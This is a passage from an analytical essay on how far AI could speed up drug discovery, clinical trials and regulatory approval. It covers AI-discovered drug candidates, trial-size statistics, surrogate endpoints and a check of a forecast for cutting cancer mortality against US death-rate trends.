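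These comparisons use a broad definition, counting drugs from "AI-native" companies, meaning companies built around AI, which may still work on targets that scientists have known for decades. The samples are also small. In phase 1, 21 of 24 drugs succeeded, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 68% to 97% for the true success rate. In phase 2, 4 of 10 succeeded, and the interval is 12% to 74%. The phase 1 advantage is therefore probably real for this group of drugs, but the phase 2 results are too few to determine whether AI-discovered drugs do better than others, worse or the same. The phase 2 comparison also depends on the benchmark, since BCG considered 40% ordinary, while PitchBook gives a current industry average of 29%.

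Better targets, which PitchBook suggested as a possible explanation for the phase 1 results, are unlikely to be the main reason. Phase 1 mostly tests safety and dose, and the benefit of choosing a better target should show up in phase 2. Bender and colleagues, cited in *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, point out that most of these projects use well-understood biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely. AI may also have made the molecules themselves safer and easier for the body to absorb. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to compare AI-discovered drugs with ordinary drugs for the same targets.

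A better phase 1 record would still be useful. If 87.5% of drugs passed phase 1 and the later rates stayed at BIO's averages, about 13% would win approval instead of 7.9%. Companies would get 1.7 times as many medicines from the same number of first trials, though none would arrive sooner. BCG called the overall effect positive but modest, according to ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center. ProMarket also reports that BCG had to assume ordinary phase 3 success rates because AI-designed drugs had no record in that phase.

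A newer count comes from a conference abstract cited in IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026), a survey by a consultancy that advises drug companies on AI. The abstract found 117 "AI-enabled" drugs in human trials by December 2025, of which 60 had completed phase 1 and 8 had completed phase 2. The phase 2 count is lower than PitchBook's 10 even though "AI-enabled" is a looser term, so the two counts must follow different rules. The scientists who tested rentosertib, many of them from Insilico, wrote in 2025 that AI-discovered drugs had failed in phase 2 about as often as other drugs. Their statement is more credible because they had reason to prefer a better figure.

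The failures IntuitionLabs lists look much like ordinary drug failures. Exscientia used AI to shorten the design stage of DSP-1181, a psychiatric drug, to under 12 months, but the drug did not meet its criteria in phase 1, and its owner dropped it in 2022. BenevolentAI's software proposed the target for an eczema cream, BEN-2293. The cream was safe in a 28-day trial with 91 adults, but it did not improve itching or inflammation enough. Schrödinger, a company that designs drugs by computer simulation, stopped testing a cancer drug in August 2025 after two patients died from the treatment.

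### Rentosertib for lung fibrosis

Rentosertib is the clearest case of an AI-discovered drug, because Insilico used AI to choose its target as well as design the molecule. The drug is meant to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which slowly fills the lungs with scar tissue. Patients typically live two to four years after diagnosis. Insilico's software combined data from scarred tissue with published papers and patents, and ranked an enzyme called TNIK as the best target of its kind. Insilico then used a generative model to design molecules that block TNIK. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that it took roughly 18 months to go from finding the target to choosing a drug candidate. Insilico then gave the drug to 78 healthy volunteers in a phase 1 trial, which began in early 2022, and ran a separate phase 1 trial in China.

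In phase 2a, doctors at 22 Chinese hospitals randomly assigned 71 patients to take a placebo or rentosertib for 12 weeks. The rentosertib doses were 30 mg once a day, 30 mg twice a day and 60 mg once a day. The doctors measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a deep breath. Insilico Medicine (2026) reports that patients who took 60 mg once a day gained 98.4 mL on average, while those on placebo lost 20.3 mL. Existing drugs only slow the loss, so a gain would be remarkable.

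However, each of the four groups had only about 18 patients. IntuitionLabs gives a 95% range of 10.9 to 185.9 mL for the gain of 98.4 mL. If results in the placebo group varied as much, the difference between the groups could be anywhere from about −5 to 242 mL, so the trial did not rule out chance. The trial's main purpose was to test safety, and the safety results were mixed. Side effects were similarly common overall in all groups, but seven patients stopped taking rentosertib because of liver problems. Four of those seven were also taking nintedanib, an approved drug for the disease. Only 67% of the patients on 60 mg once a day finished treatment, compared with 88% on placebo. If the patients who stopped were also doing worse, the average gain could look better than it was.

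Phase 3 will compare rentosertib with a placebo in 320 patients over 52 weeks. In July 2026 the trial registry listed 30 August as the estimated start date. If recruitment takes a year, the last patient will finish in August 2028, more than six years after the first volunteer took the drug. AI made the early work several times faster than usual, but the trials are moving at close to normal speed.

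### Zasocitinib for psoriasis

Zasocitinib is much closer to approval, but whether AI discovered it is debatable. It targets TYK2, an enzyme that passes on inflammation signals. Bristol Myers Squibb began selling another TYK2 drug, deucravacitinib, in 2022. The biotechnology company Nimbus Therapeutics designed zasocitinib with Schrödinger, whose software uses the laws of physics to calculate how tightly a molecule will bind. They also used machine learning to sort through large numbers of molecules. Software therefore contributed a better molecule for a known target, but people who reserve the word AI for systems that learn from data may not count the physics calculations. The Japanese company Takeda bought the drug in 2023 for $4 billion upfront.

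In a phase 3 trial, doctors compared the two TYK2 drugs directly. Stein Gold (2026) reports in *Why Zasocitinib Outperformed Deucravacitinib in New Plaque Psoriasis Data* that 36.5% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 13.9% on deucravacitinib. She led the trial and attributes the gap to zasocitinib acting more selectively on TYK2 and blocking one of the inflammation signals for longer. This is good evidence that computer-aided design can produce a better drug than conventional design did. It is weaker evidence that such design speeds up research, because Bristol Myers Squibb had already shown that blocking TYK2 helps patients.

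pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026) reports that the FDA has begun a priority review, a faster form of review, and should decide in mid-March 2027. Generate Biomedicines has also reached phase 3, with an asthma antibody called GB-0895. It moved there after phase 1 data from 96 patients, and its chief executive said the whole path to phase 3 had taken less than four years. Doctors already had an approved antibody against the same target, which made a separate phase 2 trial easier to skip.

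No drug labelled as AI-discovered had reached the market by August 2026. That is very probably still true in early December, because the FDA's decision on zasocitinib is more than three months away and neither rentosertib nor GB-0895 has finished phase 3.

### Why a stronger drug needs fewer patients

Statistics partly support Amodei's argument that drugs with large effects could get through trials quickly. Patients differ from each other for many reasons, and a trial has to detect the drug's effect among those differences. Averaging over more patients reduces the random error, but only in proportion to the square root of their number. To detect an effect half as large, a trial therefore needs four times as many patients. For a trial that compares the averages of two equal groups, statisticians use this approximation:

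patients per group ≈ 16 × (*s* / *d*)²

Here *d* is the average difference the drug makes and *s* is the standard deviation, which measures how much patients vary. The number 16 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of size *d*, and a useless drug a 5% chance of appearing to make a difference.

Suppose doctors measure the change in lung capacity after one year, *s* is 250 mL, and the hospitals together recruit 40 patients a month.

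| Drug's benefit | Patients in both groups | Recruitment | Follow-up | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 mL | 800 | 20 months | 12 months | 32 months |
| 100 mL | 200 | 5 months | 12 months | 17 months |
| 200 mL | 50 | About 1 month | 12 months | About 13 months |

The strongest drug needs one-sixteenth as many patients as the weakest, but its trial is only about 2.4 times as fast. An even stronger drug would save almost no time, because the trial cannot take less than 12 months if doctors measure the benefit after a year. The trial would be much cheaper, though, so a company could afford to test more drugs at once.

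In practice, companies cannot cut patient numbers this far. They have to choose a trial's size before they know how well the drug works, and they usually plan for a modest effect. They also need enough people to find rare harms. To have a 95% chance of seeing a side effect that affects 1 person in 1,000, a company has to treat about 3,000 people, however well the drug works. A trial with about 54 patients in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting that zasocitinib gives more patients clear skin than deucravacitinib does, but Takeda's application is based on phase 3 results from nearly 3,000 people.

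### Why the wait for an outcome remains

Three recent phase 3 trials in idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis differ greatly in size, but all follow patients for the same time.

| Drug | Patients | Follow-up | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nerandomilast | 1,177 | 52 weeks | Slowed the loss of lung function |
| Admilparant | About 1,255 | 52 weeks | Lower dose succeeded, higher dose missed its goal |
| Rentosertib | 320 | 52 weeks | No result yet |

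If Insilico divides its patients equally between rentosertib and placebo, the smallest effect its trial can detect will be about 1.6 times as large as the smallest the nerandomilast trial could detect. Insilico's trial can be smaller because the company expects a larger effect from its drug, but it will not be shorter. Even a very large trial can leave questions open. The higher dose of admilparant also slowed the disease but missed statistical significance, and Bristol Myers Squibb had not released the size of either effect when *ALOFT-IPF* (Johnson, 2026) reported the result in October.

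Companies have good reason to wait the full year in this disease. In an earlier 12-week trial, patients on nerandomilast gained a few millilitres of lung capacity. Over 52 weeks in phase 3, patients on the higher dose lost 114.7 mL, compared with 183.5 mL on placebo. The drug slowed the disease but did not stop it, although the short trial might have suggested that it would. Another drug, ziritaxestat, kept lung function steady for 12 weeks in a trial with 23 patients. Its makers then tested it in two phase 3 trials with 1,306 participants and stopped both early, in 2021, because the benefits no longer seemed to justify the risks. Rentosertib's encouraging figures also come from a small 12-week trial.

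When the endpoint is survival, the wait depends on how quickly patients die. Researchers describe the effect with a hazard ratio, which compares the death rates in the two groups. A ratio of 0.40 means that at any moment patients on the drug are dying at 40% of the rate of the others. The number of deaths a trial needs is approximately:

deaths needed ≈ 31.4 / (ln hazard ratio)²

A trial needs about 630 deaths to detect the benefit of a drug with a hazard ratio of 0.80, but only about 37 for a drug with a ratio of 0.40. Daraxonrasib, a pancreatic cancer drug that the FDA approved in August 2026, had a ratio of 0.40 in its phase 3 trial. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* reports that patients with the relevant mutations typically lived 13.2 months with the drug and 6.6 months without it.

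With 400 such patients, divided equally, 37 deaths would occur in under two months. If the drug worked equally well against a cancer that kills 5% of untreated patients a year, 37 deaths among 400 patients would take more than two and a half years. Recruiting more patients would shorten that wait, so AI-assisted recruitment could matter more than the earlier calculation suggests. But a larger trial would help only if the drug began to save lives soon after patients started taking it.

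Fractures pose a similar problem in trials of osteoporosis drugs. According to an article from Asimov Press, these trials typically enrol 10,000 to 16,000 people and follow them for three to five years, at a cost of $500 million to $1 billion. Doctors could measure bone density much sooner, but whether they can rely on this surrogate endpoint depends on the evidence that it predicts fractures and on what regulators will accept.

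Ruxandra Teslo, a scientist who writes about drug development, told Transformer that improving the odds that a drug works does not speed up proving that it works. She wants more and faster early trials in people. The best reply from the optimists' side came from a reader at Asimov Press, who argued that nobody would need 15 years of further studies if every patient with a chronic disease were healthy by every measure a few months after taking a new drug.

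That reply is right about diseases in which recovery is visible. Psoriasis patients can see within 16 weeks whether their skin is clear, and a drug that reversed lung scarring would show a clear benefit long before the year was over. Doctors would still have to check whether the recovery lasted and whether the drug caused harm later, but they could do some of that after approval. However, even a perfect drug for preventing disease in healthy people shows no benefit until people in the comparison group start to fall ill.

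## What regulators would have to accept

How long a company has to wait for an outcome depends partly on which outcomes regulators will accept as proof. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei urged regulators to prepare to accept quicker evidence. Much of the essay argues for stricter control of AI, including a power for governments to block dangerous models, but in medicine he worries that rules made for a slower age will hold back good drugs.

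Amodei says a drug candidate typically takes 7 to 8 years to get past the FDA or the European Medicines Agency (EMA), its counterpart in the European Union. He attributes this partly to the regulators' assumption that most candidates don't work and that many of those that do are unsafe. He thinks AI will probably produce more and much better candidates, and that without reform it "will simply jam or overload this system".

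The regulators' assumption is correct for today's drugs, since only about 8% of those that enter trials are approved. It would become too pessimistic if AI-discovered drugs did much better, but their phase 2 results don't yet show that they do. Companies' trials take up most of the 7 to 8 years, and the regulator's review takes only about one.

A backlog is still possible. The FDA approves around 50 new drugs a year, and ten times as many applications would require far more reviewers. Companies pay a fee of more than $4 million for a full application, so fee revenue would rise with the number of applications, but new reviewers would need training. Trials could also run short of patients. If AI put ten times as many candidates into trials and each had twice the usual effect, each trial would need a quarter as many patients, but the trials together would still need 2.5 times as many.

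The FDA has tried to speed up its own work with AI. Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, describes Elsa, a language model that helps its staff write and summarise reports. By July, both the agency's chief AI officer and Marty Makary, the commissioner who had championed Elsa, had left, though the acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, said AI was still a top priority. The FDA also aimed to decide on selected drugs within one or two months through its national priority voucher program, but The Cancer Letter's *FDA shelves Commissioner’s National Priority Voucher program* (2026) reports that the agency is phasing out the program after months of dormancy.

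### Six substitutes for slower tests

Amodei lists six ways AI could replace slow or expensive steps. He wants agencies to consider setting the standards now, so that companies can use each method as soon as it works. He does not ask regulators to accept all six immediately.

| Substitute | What it would replace | What regulators accept in late 2026 | What they usually still want |
|---|---|---|---|
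| Simulated drug behaviour | Some studies of dosing and drug interactions | Simulations for particular questions | Measurements in people |
| Predicted toxicity | Some animal tests | Alternatives for a few kinds of harm | Animal studies of long-term harm |
| Better dose selection | Trial groups on different doses | Modelled schedules for well-studied drugs | Trials of a new drug's dose |
| Biomarker validation | Years of separate studies | AI that helps to score liver biopsies | Trial data linking the biomarker to health |
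| Computer-built control groups | Some or all comparison patients | Statistical adjustment, and outside controls in special cases | A randomised comparison |
| Surrogate endpoints | Waiting for survival or disability | Many, especially for cancer | Often a later trial to confirm the benefit |

The FDA set out its general approach in a 2025 draft, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making*. A company first states the exact question its model will help answer. It then assesses the risk, which depends on how heavily the decision relies on the model and how much harm a wrong decision could do. The greater the risk, the more evidence the company needs that the model is credible. The law firm Hogan Lovells notes that the draft does not cover drug discovery, so a company can use any AI to design a molecule.

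The FDA's drug centre handled more than 500 submissions with AI components between 2016 and 2023, according to *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*. In January 2026 it published ten principles for using AI in drug development, written with the EMA. The FDA's 2025 guidance on AI was still a draft in mid-2026. In November the FDA (2026) said a key priority was a regulatory framework for "super intelligence", the US government's new name for AI.

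### Simulated doses

Pharmacokinetic models calculate how much of a drug is in the body over time, and pharmacodynamic models calculate what that amount does. In the simplest case, the body removes half of the drug in every period of length *h*, its half-life:

amount left after time *t* = dose × (½)^(*t*/*h*)

If a drug's half-life is 6 hours, one-sixteenth of a dose remains after a day. More detailed models represent each organ separately and simulate many patients whose livers and kidneys work at different speeds.

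These models are most reliable when they start from measurements in people, and regulators have accepted some of them for years. For example, the FDA accepted simulations in place of some drug-interaction studies of ibrutinib, a blood cancer drug. Most such models use conventional equations. Predicting how a new molecule will behave before anyone has taken it is harder, and AI has a much shorter record at that task.

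Choosing a dose also requires knowing how the benefit changes with the amount of drug. European regulators in 2019 and the FDA in 2020 approved a new schedule for the cancer drug pembrolizumab, with a double dose every six weeks instead of a single dose every three. They relied largely on modelling, and the FDA had first rejected the proposal. Thousands of patients had already taken pembrolizumab in trials, which is not true of a new drug. Only the lower dose of admilparant succeeded in phase 3, a result few models would have predicted.

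A good prediction would mainly make trials smaller. With one dose group instead of three, rentosertib's phase 2a trial would have needed about half as many patients, but each would still have spent 12 weeks in it.

Swissinfo reports that in April the FDA announced plans for a pilot programme on AI in early trials, which it called a "critical bottleneck". Companies and academics commenting on the plan asked for clearer objectives and specific measures of success, according to RAPS's *FDA asked to clarify AI pilot objectives for early-phase clinical trials*.

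### Predicted harm in place of animal tests

Animal tests are an imperfect standard for AI to match. FDA's *Reducing Animal Testing in Nonclinical Studies* (2026) describes TGN1412, an antibody that caused no visible harm in monkeys at up to 500 times the planned human dose. In 2006 six healthy volunteers took it, and within minutes their immune systems overreacted so violently that several organs failed. The antibody's target works differently in people and monkeys. Laboratory tests on human immune cells can now warn of such reactions, although a paper the FDA cites found that one of these tests, which uses whole blood, predicted the TGN1412 reaction poorly.

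Validated alternatives to animal tests exist for some kinds of harm, including skin allergy and impurities that damage DNA, but not yet for harm to a developing foetus or harm from long-term use. A promising test for liver damage uses a chip lined with living human liver cells. Nexithon Technologies' *FDA Renamed 'Animal' Out of the Rulebook. Now Comes the Hard Part* (2026) reports that in a study of 27 drugs, the chip detected 87% of the harmful ones, missing about one in eight, and raised no false alarms. But 27 drugs are too few to show how it would perform on thousands of unfamiliar molecules. By October, the FDA had not yet qualified it (formally accepted it for a stated use).

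On 21 September 2026 the FDA (2026) changed "animal" tests to "nonclinical" tests throughout the relevant rules. The new wording makes clear that companies may submit evidence from cells or computer models, which a 2022 law already allowed. The rule does not ban animal studies or change the standard of evidence. In a March draft, the FDA had explained how to validate an alternative to animal tests: define its purpose, and show that it is relevant to human biology, gives reproducible results and helps with the regulator's decision.

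The largest practical change so far concerns antibodies for diseases other than cancer. In a December 2025 draft, the FDA said companies could skip six-month monkey studies if they had three-month studies and a broader assessment of the risks. A typical antibody programme uses 144 monkeys at up to $50,000 each. The total of up to $7.2 million is about 1% of the $650–750 million the FDA gives as the cost of developing an antibody. The shorter study saves three months, about 3% of the 9 years that development can take. Patients may gain less time than that, because companies often run long animal studies alongside early human trials.

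The EMA joined the FDA and other regulators at a workshop on alternatives to animal testing in July 2025. Their cooperation matters because a company that wants to sell a drug worldwide has to satisfy the strictest of them. Outside experts quoted in RAPS's *Experts say FDA’s plan to reduce animal testing is already seeing success* see early results from the FDA's plan, but expect it to be hard to expand and to align with other countries' rules.

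### Computer-built control groups

Amodei also proposes synthetic control arms, which would replace some or all of the patients who receive a placebo or an existing treatment. Researchers can build one from the records of earlier patients, or train a model to predict how each person in the trial would have fared without the drug.

In the more cautious version, the trial keeps its control group and uses the predictions only to reduce random variation. If the predictions have a correlation *r* with the real outcomes, the trial needs:

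patients needed = usual number × (1 − *r*²)

A correlation of 0.5 reduces the number of patients needed by 25%. The lung trial that needed 800 patients to detect a 50 mL benefit would need 600. Recruitment would take 15 months instead of 20, and the whole trial 27 months instead of 32. The EMA endorsed a method of this kind in 2022 for trials that measure an outcome on a continuous scale. The method is fairly safe because random assignment still keeps the comparison fair, so poor predictions mean the company needs more patients but do not make a useless drug look effective.

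Replacing the whole control group would save much more. If researchers knew exactly how untreated patients would fare, 200 people on the drug would be enough, and the trial would take 17 months. But an error in predicting how untreated patients would fare would look like an effect of the drug. In the phase 3 trial of nerandomilast, patients on placebo lost 183.5 mL of lung capacity in a year. If a model had predicted a loss of 233.5 mL, a drug that did nothing would have appeared to save 50 mL, no matter how many patients took it.

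Regulators accept a control group from outside the trial mainly when the disease is rare or deadly, its course is predictable, and the drug's effect is too large for a modest error in the comparison to explain. In 2017 the FDA approved cerliponase alfa, for a fatal childhood brain disease, by comparing treated children with records of untreated ones. A drug as powerful as those Amodei expects could be approved on similar evidence, but not one that only slightly slows a disease whose course varies between patients.

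### Why a surrogate endpoint can mislead

Surrogate endpoints could save the most time, because trials that use them don't have to wait for outcomes such as survival. For a surrogate to be good, a drug that improves the surrogate measure must also improve patients' lives. Showing that patients with better readings live longer is not enough.

In the late 1980s, heart doctors learned that a drug can improve a surrogate and still increase deaths. Patients who had frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die, so doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed the extra beats. A large American trial then compared two of these drugs, encainide and flecainide, with placebo in about 1,500 patients whose extra beats the drugs had suppressed. Within about ten months, 63 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 on placebo.

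AI can learn from a million health records which biomarkers go with illness, but only trials show whether changing a biomarker with a drug also changes the outcome, and each trial adds only one or two comparisons. For a completely new kind of drug, there are no earlier trials to learn from. Transformer calls the plan "a bit circular" because AI could help validate biomarkers that shorten trials, but would need data from trials run at today's pace to do so.

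Data from old trials can solve part of this circular problem. Teslo's *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* describes a 12-year effort to get bone density qualified as an endpoint for osteoporosis drugs. She blames the delay on data scattered among companies, too little funding for work that benefits every competitor, and a slow, unclear official process. AI could have analysed the data faster, but the companies would still have had to agree to share them.

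AI has made more progress in measuring biomarkers that regulators already use. In 2025 the EMA and then the FDA qualified AIM-NASH, a program that helps pathologists score liver biopsies in trials for a fatty liver disease. It makes the scores more consistent and quicker to produce, but the liver still needs time to heal before the final biopsy.

### Accelerated approval

The FDA introduced accelerated approval in 1992, during the AIDS epidemic, so that patients with serious diseases would not have to wait for final proof. The FDA can let a company sell a drug that improves a surrogate endpoint "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit, but the company has to run a confirmatory trial. If that trial fails, the agency can withdraw the approval, as 이 (2026) explains to investors in *가속승인*. The EMA has a similar scheme, conditional authorisation, which companies must renew every year.

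This worked well for HIV, because drugs that keep the virus out of the blood also keep patients alive. The record in cancer is more mixed. In a 2024 paper in the medical journal JAMA, Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff followed 46 uses of cancer drugs that had received accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017. After more than five years, confirmatory trials had shown a clinical benefit for 20 of them (43%). The drugs may still help patients in the other 26 uses, since some trials were unfinished and others had measured another surrogate. But patients had taken them for years without knowing whether they would live longer or better.

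Withdrawing a drug can be slow. The FDA approved Makena, an injection to prevent premature birth, in 2011. A larger trial found no benefit in 2019, and the FDA proposed withdrawal in 2020. The manufacturer objected, and the drug stayed on the market until April 2023. A 2022 law lets the FDA require that a confirmatory trial start before approval and gives it a faster withdrawal procedure.

Amodei wants agencies to consider "more radical and flexible mechanisms" for accelerated approval, because he expects many treatments that work very well "out of the blue". He doesn't describe these mechanisms, though he says they must not lead to "a crop of snake-oil drugs". Early approval gets a drug to patients sooner but doesn't speed up the proof that it works. That tradeoff is worthwhile if most of the drugs work. But if AI mainly produced more candidates of the same quality, patients would get more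 drugs that later fail.

Regulators accept surrogate endpoints for regular as well as accelerated approvals, so surrogates are more common than the debate about accelerated approval suggests. In September 2026 the FDA granted accelerated approval to sevabertinib for a genetically defined form of lung cancer, according to The Cancer Letter's *FDA grants accelerated approval to sevabertinib* (2026). But RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* reports that most adult cancer drug approvals over two decades were regular approvals for new uses of a drug, based on surrogate endpoints. Regulators already allow much of the shortcut that Amodei wants for many cancers. He considers new surrogates particularly important for ageing and for diseases that destroy brain cells.

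### Teslo's case for more early trials

Teslo wrote her article in reply to a podcast interview in which Amodei said that better drugs could shorten clinical trials to about a year. She argues that improving a drug's odds of success does not reduce the time needed to prove that it works.

Osteoporosis is her best example. Researchers can test drugs for it in rats without ovaries, whose bones weaken much as women's do after menopause. Results in these rats predict human results so well that 83.7% of phase 3 trials succeed, compared with an average of 57.8%. Yet only two candidates remain in late-stage development, because the fracture trials are so long and expensive. Each trial costs up to $1 billion, so at that success rate, phase 3 spending per successful drug is up to about $1.2 billion. Perfect prediction would reduce that only to the cost of one trial.

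She is right that certainty alone saves no time, because a small effect takes just as large a trial to confirm when researchers are already sure of it. But Amodei also expects larger effects, which can shorten a trial to little more than the follow-up period. A one-year trial is therefore plausible if doctors can see the benefit within a few months, but impossible if the endpoint takes three years to measure.

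Slow endpoints also influence which diseases companies work on. According to a 2015 study of cancer research cited by Teslo, the FDA had accepted surrogate endpoints for about 92% of blood cancer approvals and about half of solid tumour approvals. Blood cancers attracted 112% more private investment. The study estimated that getting a treatment to market one year sooner raises investment by 7 to 23%. If AI produced better drugs for every disease and the endpoints stayed the same, companies would still favour diseases whose endpoints can be measured sooner.

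Her alternative, more early trials, would also help AI. Drug-design models have trained mostly on data from cells and animals, and she thinks they need far more data from people. In *Clinic-in-the-Loop*, Teslo describes trials as engines of discovery and says their results should feed back into the design of the next drug.

She recommends the Australian system as a way to start these trials sooner. An ethics committee approves most early trials there, and the company only has to notify the regulator, which can still inspect or stop them. In informal interviews, people in the industry told her that this is about twice as fast as in the United States. The think tank IFP also favours faster early trials but points out that the FDA's formal review lasts only 30 days. IFP blames unclear and excessive requirements more, especially those for manufacturing, so removing the review alone might save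 little time.

Finding failures early would help more than starting a trial a few months sooner, which does little for a single drug. If a small trial showed after two years that a target was wrong, rather than a phase 2 trial after six, the company could begin its next attempt four years sooner.

### How much proof a new drug needs

In an article for the Petrie-Flom Center, Wendy Netter Epstein, a law professor, and Sarfaraz Niazi, who develops biological drugs and advises regulators, propose a rule for deciding which trials to keep. Regulators would state what uncertainty each requirement is meant to resolve. They would accept a validated model or a smaller study if either could resolve it, and require a randomised trial if nothing else could.

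They compare two extremes: a biosimilar, which is a near copy of a biological drug that doctors already use, and an Alzheimer's drug that acts on a mechanism nobody has ever tested in patients. Laboratory instruments can compare the biosimilar with the original in great detail, so another trial of its benefit may add almost nothing. For the Alzheimer's drug, the main uncertainty is whether changing the mechanism helps people, and only a trial can settle that, no matter how high a probability the model assigns. Niazi has a professional interest in easier rules for biosimilars, but the FDA has increasingly accepted his argument about them.

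The rule is awkward for Amodei's prediction because the drugs that would do most to end diseases are likely to have new mechanisms, and such drugs need the most proof. Regulators can most safely shorten the path to approval for drugs that resemble existing ones.

Epstein and Niazi would also require companies to test their models against real patients' outcomes rather than other models, and to show reviewers the training data, assumptions and known failures. Amodei's essay doesn't conflict with these conditions. He, Teslo, Epstein and Niazi all want regulators to drop tests that no longer add useful information, and Amodei and Teslo both want better endpoints.

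They could still disagree about what should count as a treatment that works "out of the blue". If Amodei means one that has already produced a large, visible recovery in an early trial, Epstein and Niazi's rule would allow a shorter path, because that result would have removed much of the uncertainty. If he means one that a very capable AI predicts will work, their rule would still require the trial.

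## What the prediction means for cancer

Amodei's prediction is easiest to check for cancer, because his 2024 essay sets a numerical target for it and US death records go back to 1930. From those records, one can work out how much another 50 to 100 years of ordinary progress would change the death rate, and therefore how much it would change if that progress took only a decade. The answer also depends on what counts as a cure, which is less obvious for cancer than for an infection.

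### Hundreds of diseases that keep changing

A cancer starts when changes in a cell's DNA, called mutations, let the cell multiply when it should not. Chronic myeloid leukaemia fits this outline fairly well, since one overactive enzyme drives it, but most cancers are more complicated. Transformer counts over 200 different diseases as cancer, each affecting its own combination of cell types and organs. Two patients with the same diagnosis can have different mutations, and so can two parts of one tumour.

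Emilia Javorsky is a physician at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. She told the Center for Humane Technology's podcast that cancer has kept looking more complex as measurements have improved. Biologists now study a tumour's interactions with the immune system and blood supply as well as its mutations. Some tumours release proteins that prepare distant organs for the cancer before any cancer cells spread there.

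Tumours also evolve during treatment. Cells make errors copying their DNA when they divide, and a few of these errors happen to protect a cell from a drug. Suppose a tumour has a billion cells and one in ten million can survive the drug. Treatment kills all but about 100 cells, far too few for a scan to detect. If their number doubles every month, the tumour is back to its old size in about two years, and the same drug no longer works.

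Doctors try to prevent this by combining drugs. If one cell in ten million resists the first drug, one in ten million resists the second, and the two kinds of resistance are unrelated, only one cell in 100 trillion resists both. A tumour of a billion cells would then have about a 1 in 100,000 chance of containing such a cell. Real combinations do less well, partly because a single mutation can protect a cell against both drugs and partly because patients often cannot tolerate two drugs at full dose. An AI could help choose combinations, but it would need data on which resistant cells a patient has, and a biopsy samples only part of the tumour.

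### What counts as a cure

A patient is in remission when the signs of cancer have decreased or disappeared. Doctors start to speak of a cure when a complete remission has lasted long enough that the cancer is unlikely to return. For many cancers that takes about five years, though some breast cancers come back much later.

Other patients live with a cancer that drugs keep under control. *Cancer statistics, 2026* (Siegel, Kratzer and colleagues) reports that five-year survival for chronic myeloid leukaemia rose from 22% in the mid-1970s to 70% for people diagnosed in 2015–2021. Most patients now have a near-normal life expectancy thanks to imatinib and similar drugs, but many must keep taking them. Siegel said in the American Cancer Society's *ACS Annual Statistics Report* (2026) that research had turned many cancers "from a death sentence into a chronic disease". If every cancer became like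 chronic myeloid leukaemia, very few people would die of cancer, but it would not be a relic of the past.

Statisticians can measure a country's progress against cancer by survival, new cases or deaths. Five-year survival can rise without anyone living longer. If doctors find a man's tumour when he is 67 and he dies of it at 70, he counts as having died within five years. If a scan finds it at 64 and treatment makes no difference, he still dies at 70 but counts as a five-year survivor. A change in the mix of tumours can also raise the figure. Five-year survival for pancreatic cancer rose from 4% to 13% after the mid-1990s, partly because doctors were finding more of a milder type by accident. Siegel and colleagues therefore consider the death rate a better measure of progress.

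### The 2024 forecast and the death rate

Amodei wrote that cancer death rates had fallen by about 2% a year for the last few decades, so human scientists were already on track to eliminate most cancer this century. With powerful AI, he thought, "reductions of 95% or more in both mortality and incidence seem possible". Incidence is the rate of new cases. He hoped these reductions would come from very selective drugs that stop cancers at their earliest stage and from treatments tailored to the genome of each patient's tumour. Such tailored treatments already exist but take a lot of expert time.

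His figure of 2% is too high for the country as a whole. Siegel and colleagues report that the US death rate, adjusted for the ageing of the population, fell by 34% from its peak in 1991 to 2023. Over 32 years, that is:

yearly fall = 1 − (1 − 0.34)^(1/32) ≈ 1.3%

The fall has sped up a little, from 1.0% a year before 2001 to 1.5% since. Since 2001 it has been 1.8% a year among men, close to Amodei's figure, and 1.3% among women. Such differences matter over a century because they compound. If the rate falls by a fraction *r* each year, the share left after *n* years is (1 − *r*)ⁿ.

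| Yearly fall | Where the figure comes from | Total fall after 50 years | Total fall after 100 years | Time to reach 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3% | US average, 1991–2023 | 48% | 73% | About 230 years |
| 1.5% | US average since 2001 | 53% | 78% | About 200 years |
| 2% | Amodei's essay | 64% | 87% | About 150 years |
| 3% | Pace needed to reach 95% in a century | 78% | 95% | About 100 years |

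Even at the pace Amodei assumed, a century of progress would fall short of his target. At the actual pace, it would cut the death rate by 73%. The American Cancer Society expects about 626,000 cancer deaths in the United States in 2026. With the same population, a 73% cut would leave about 169,000 a year, and a 95% cut about 31,000. Fifty years of progress, the lower end of his prediction, would leave about 326,000. Saving 300,000 to 457,000 lives a year would be one of the greatest achievements in medicine, but cancer would still be a common cause of death.

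The deadline makes the target even harder to meet. The death rate would have to fall by about 26% every year from now on to be 95% lower by late 2036. Patients who are already ill would have to benefit almost immediately from drugs, most of which have not yet entered a trial.

Amodei could fairly reply that he expected the 95% fall to come from new kinds of treatment, not from past trends continuing. New treatments can make death rates fall faster. Deaths from melanoma, a skin cancer, fell by almost 6% a year between 2013 and 2017, after the first effective drugs for advanced cases arrived. At that speed, a cancer's death rate would fall by 95% in about 50 years. But the fall in melanoma deaths then slowed to 1.2% a year, and progress against breast and prostate cancer has slowed too. To reach 95%, researchers would need repeated breakthroughs of this size in nearly every common cancer.

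Siegel and colleagues attribute the national trend to less smoking, earlier detection and better treatment, and some of that progress had little to do with laboratories. The share of American adults who smoke dropped from 42% in 1964 to 11% in 2023, though smoking still causes about 183,000 cancer deaths a year, 29% of the total. Ten times as many discoveries in biology would not make people quit smoking ten times as fast, so the 73% probably overstates what compressed research alone would achieve. However, treatment has contributed more in the past decade than before, which is a reason to raise the estimate.

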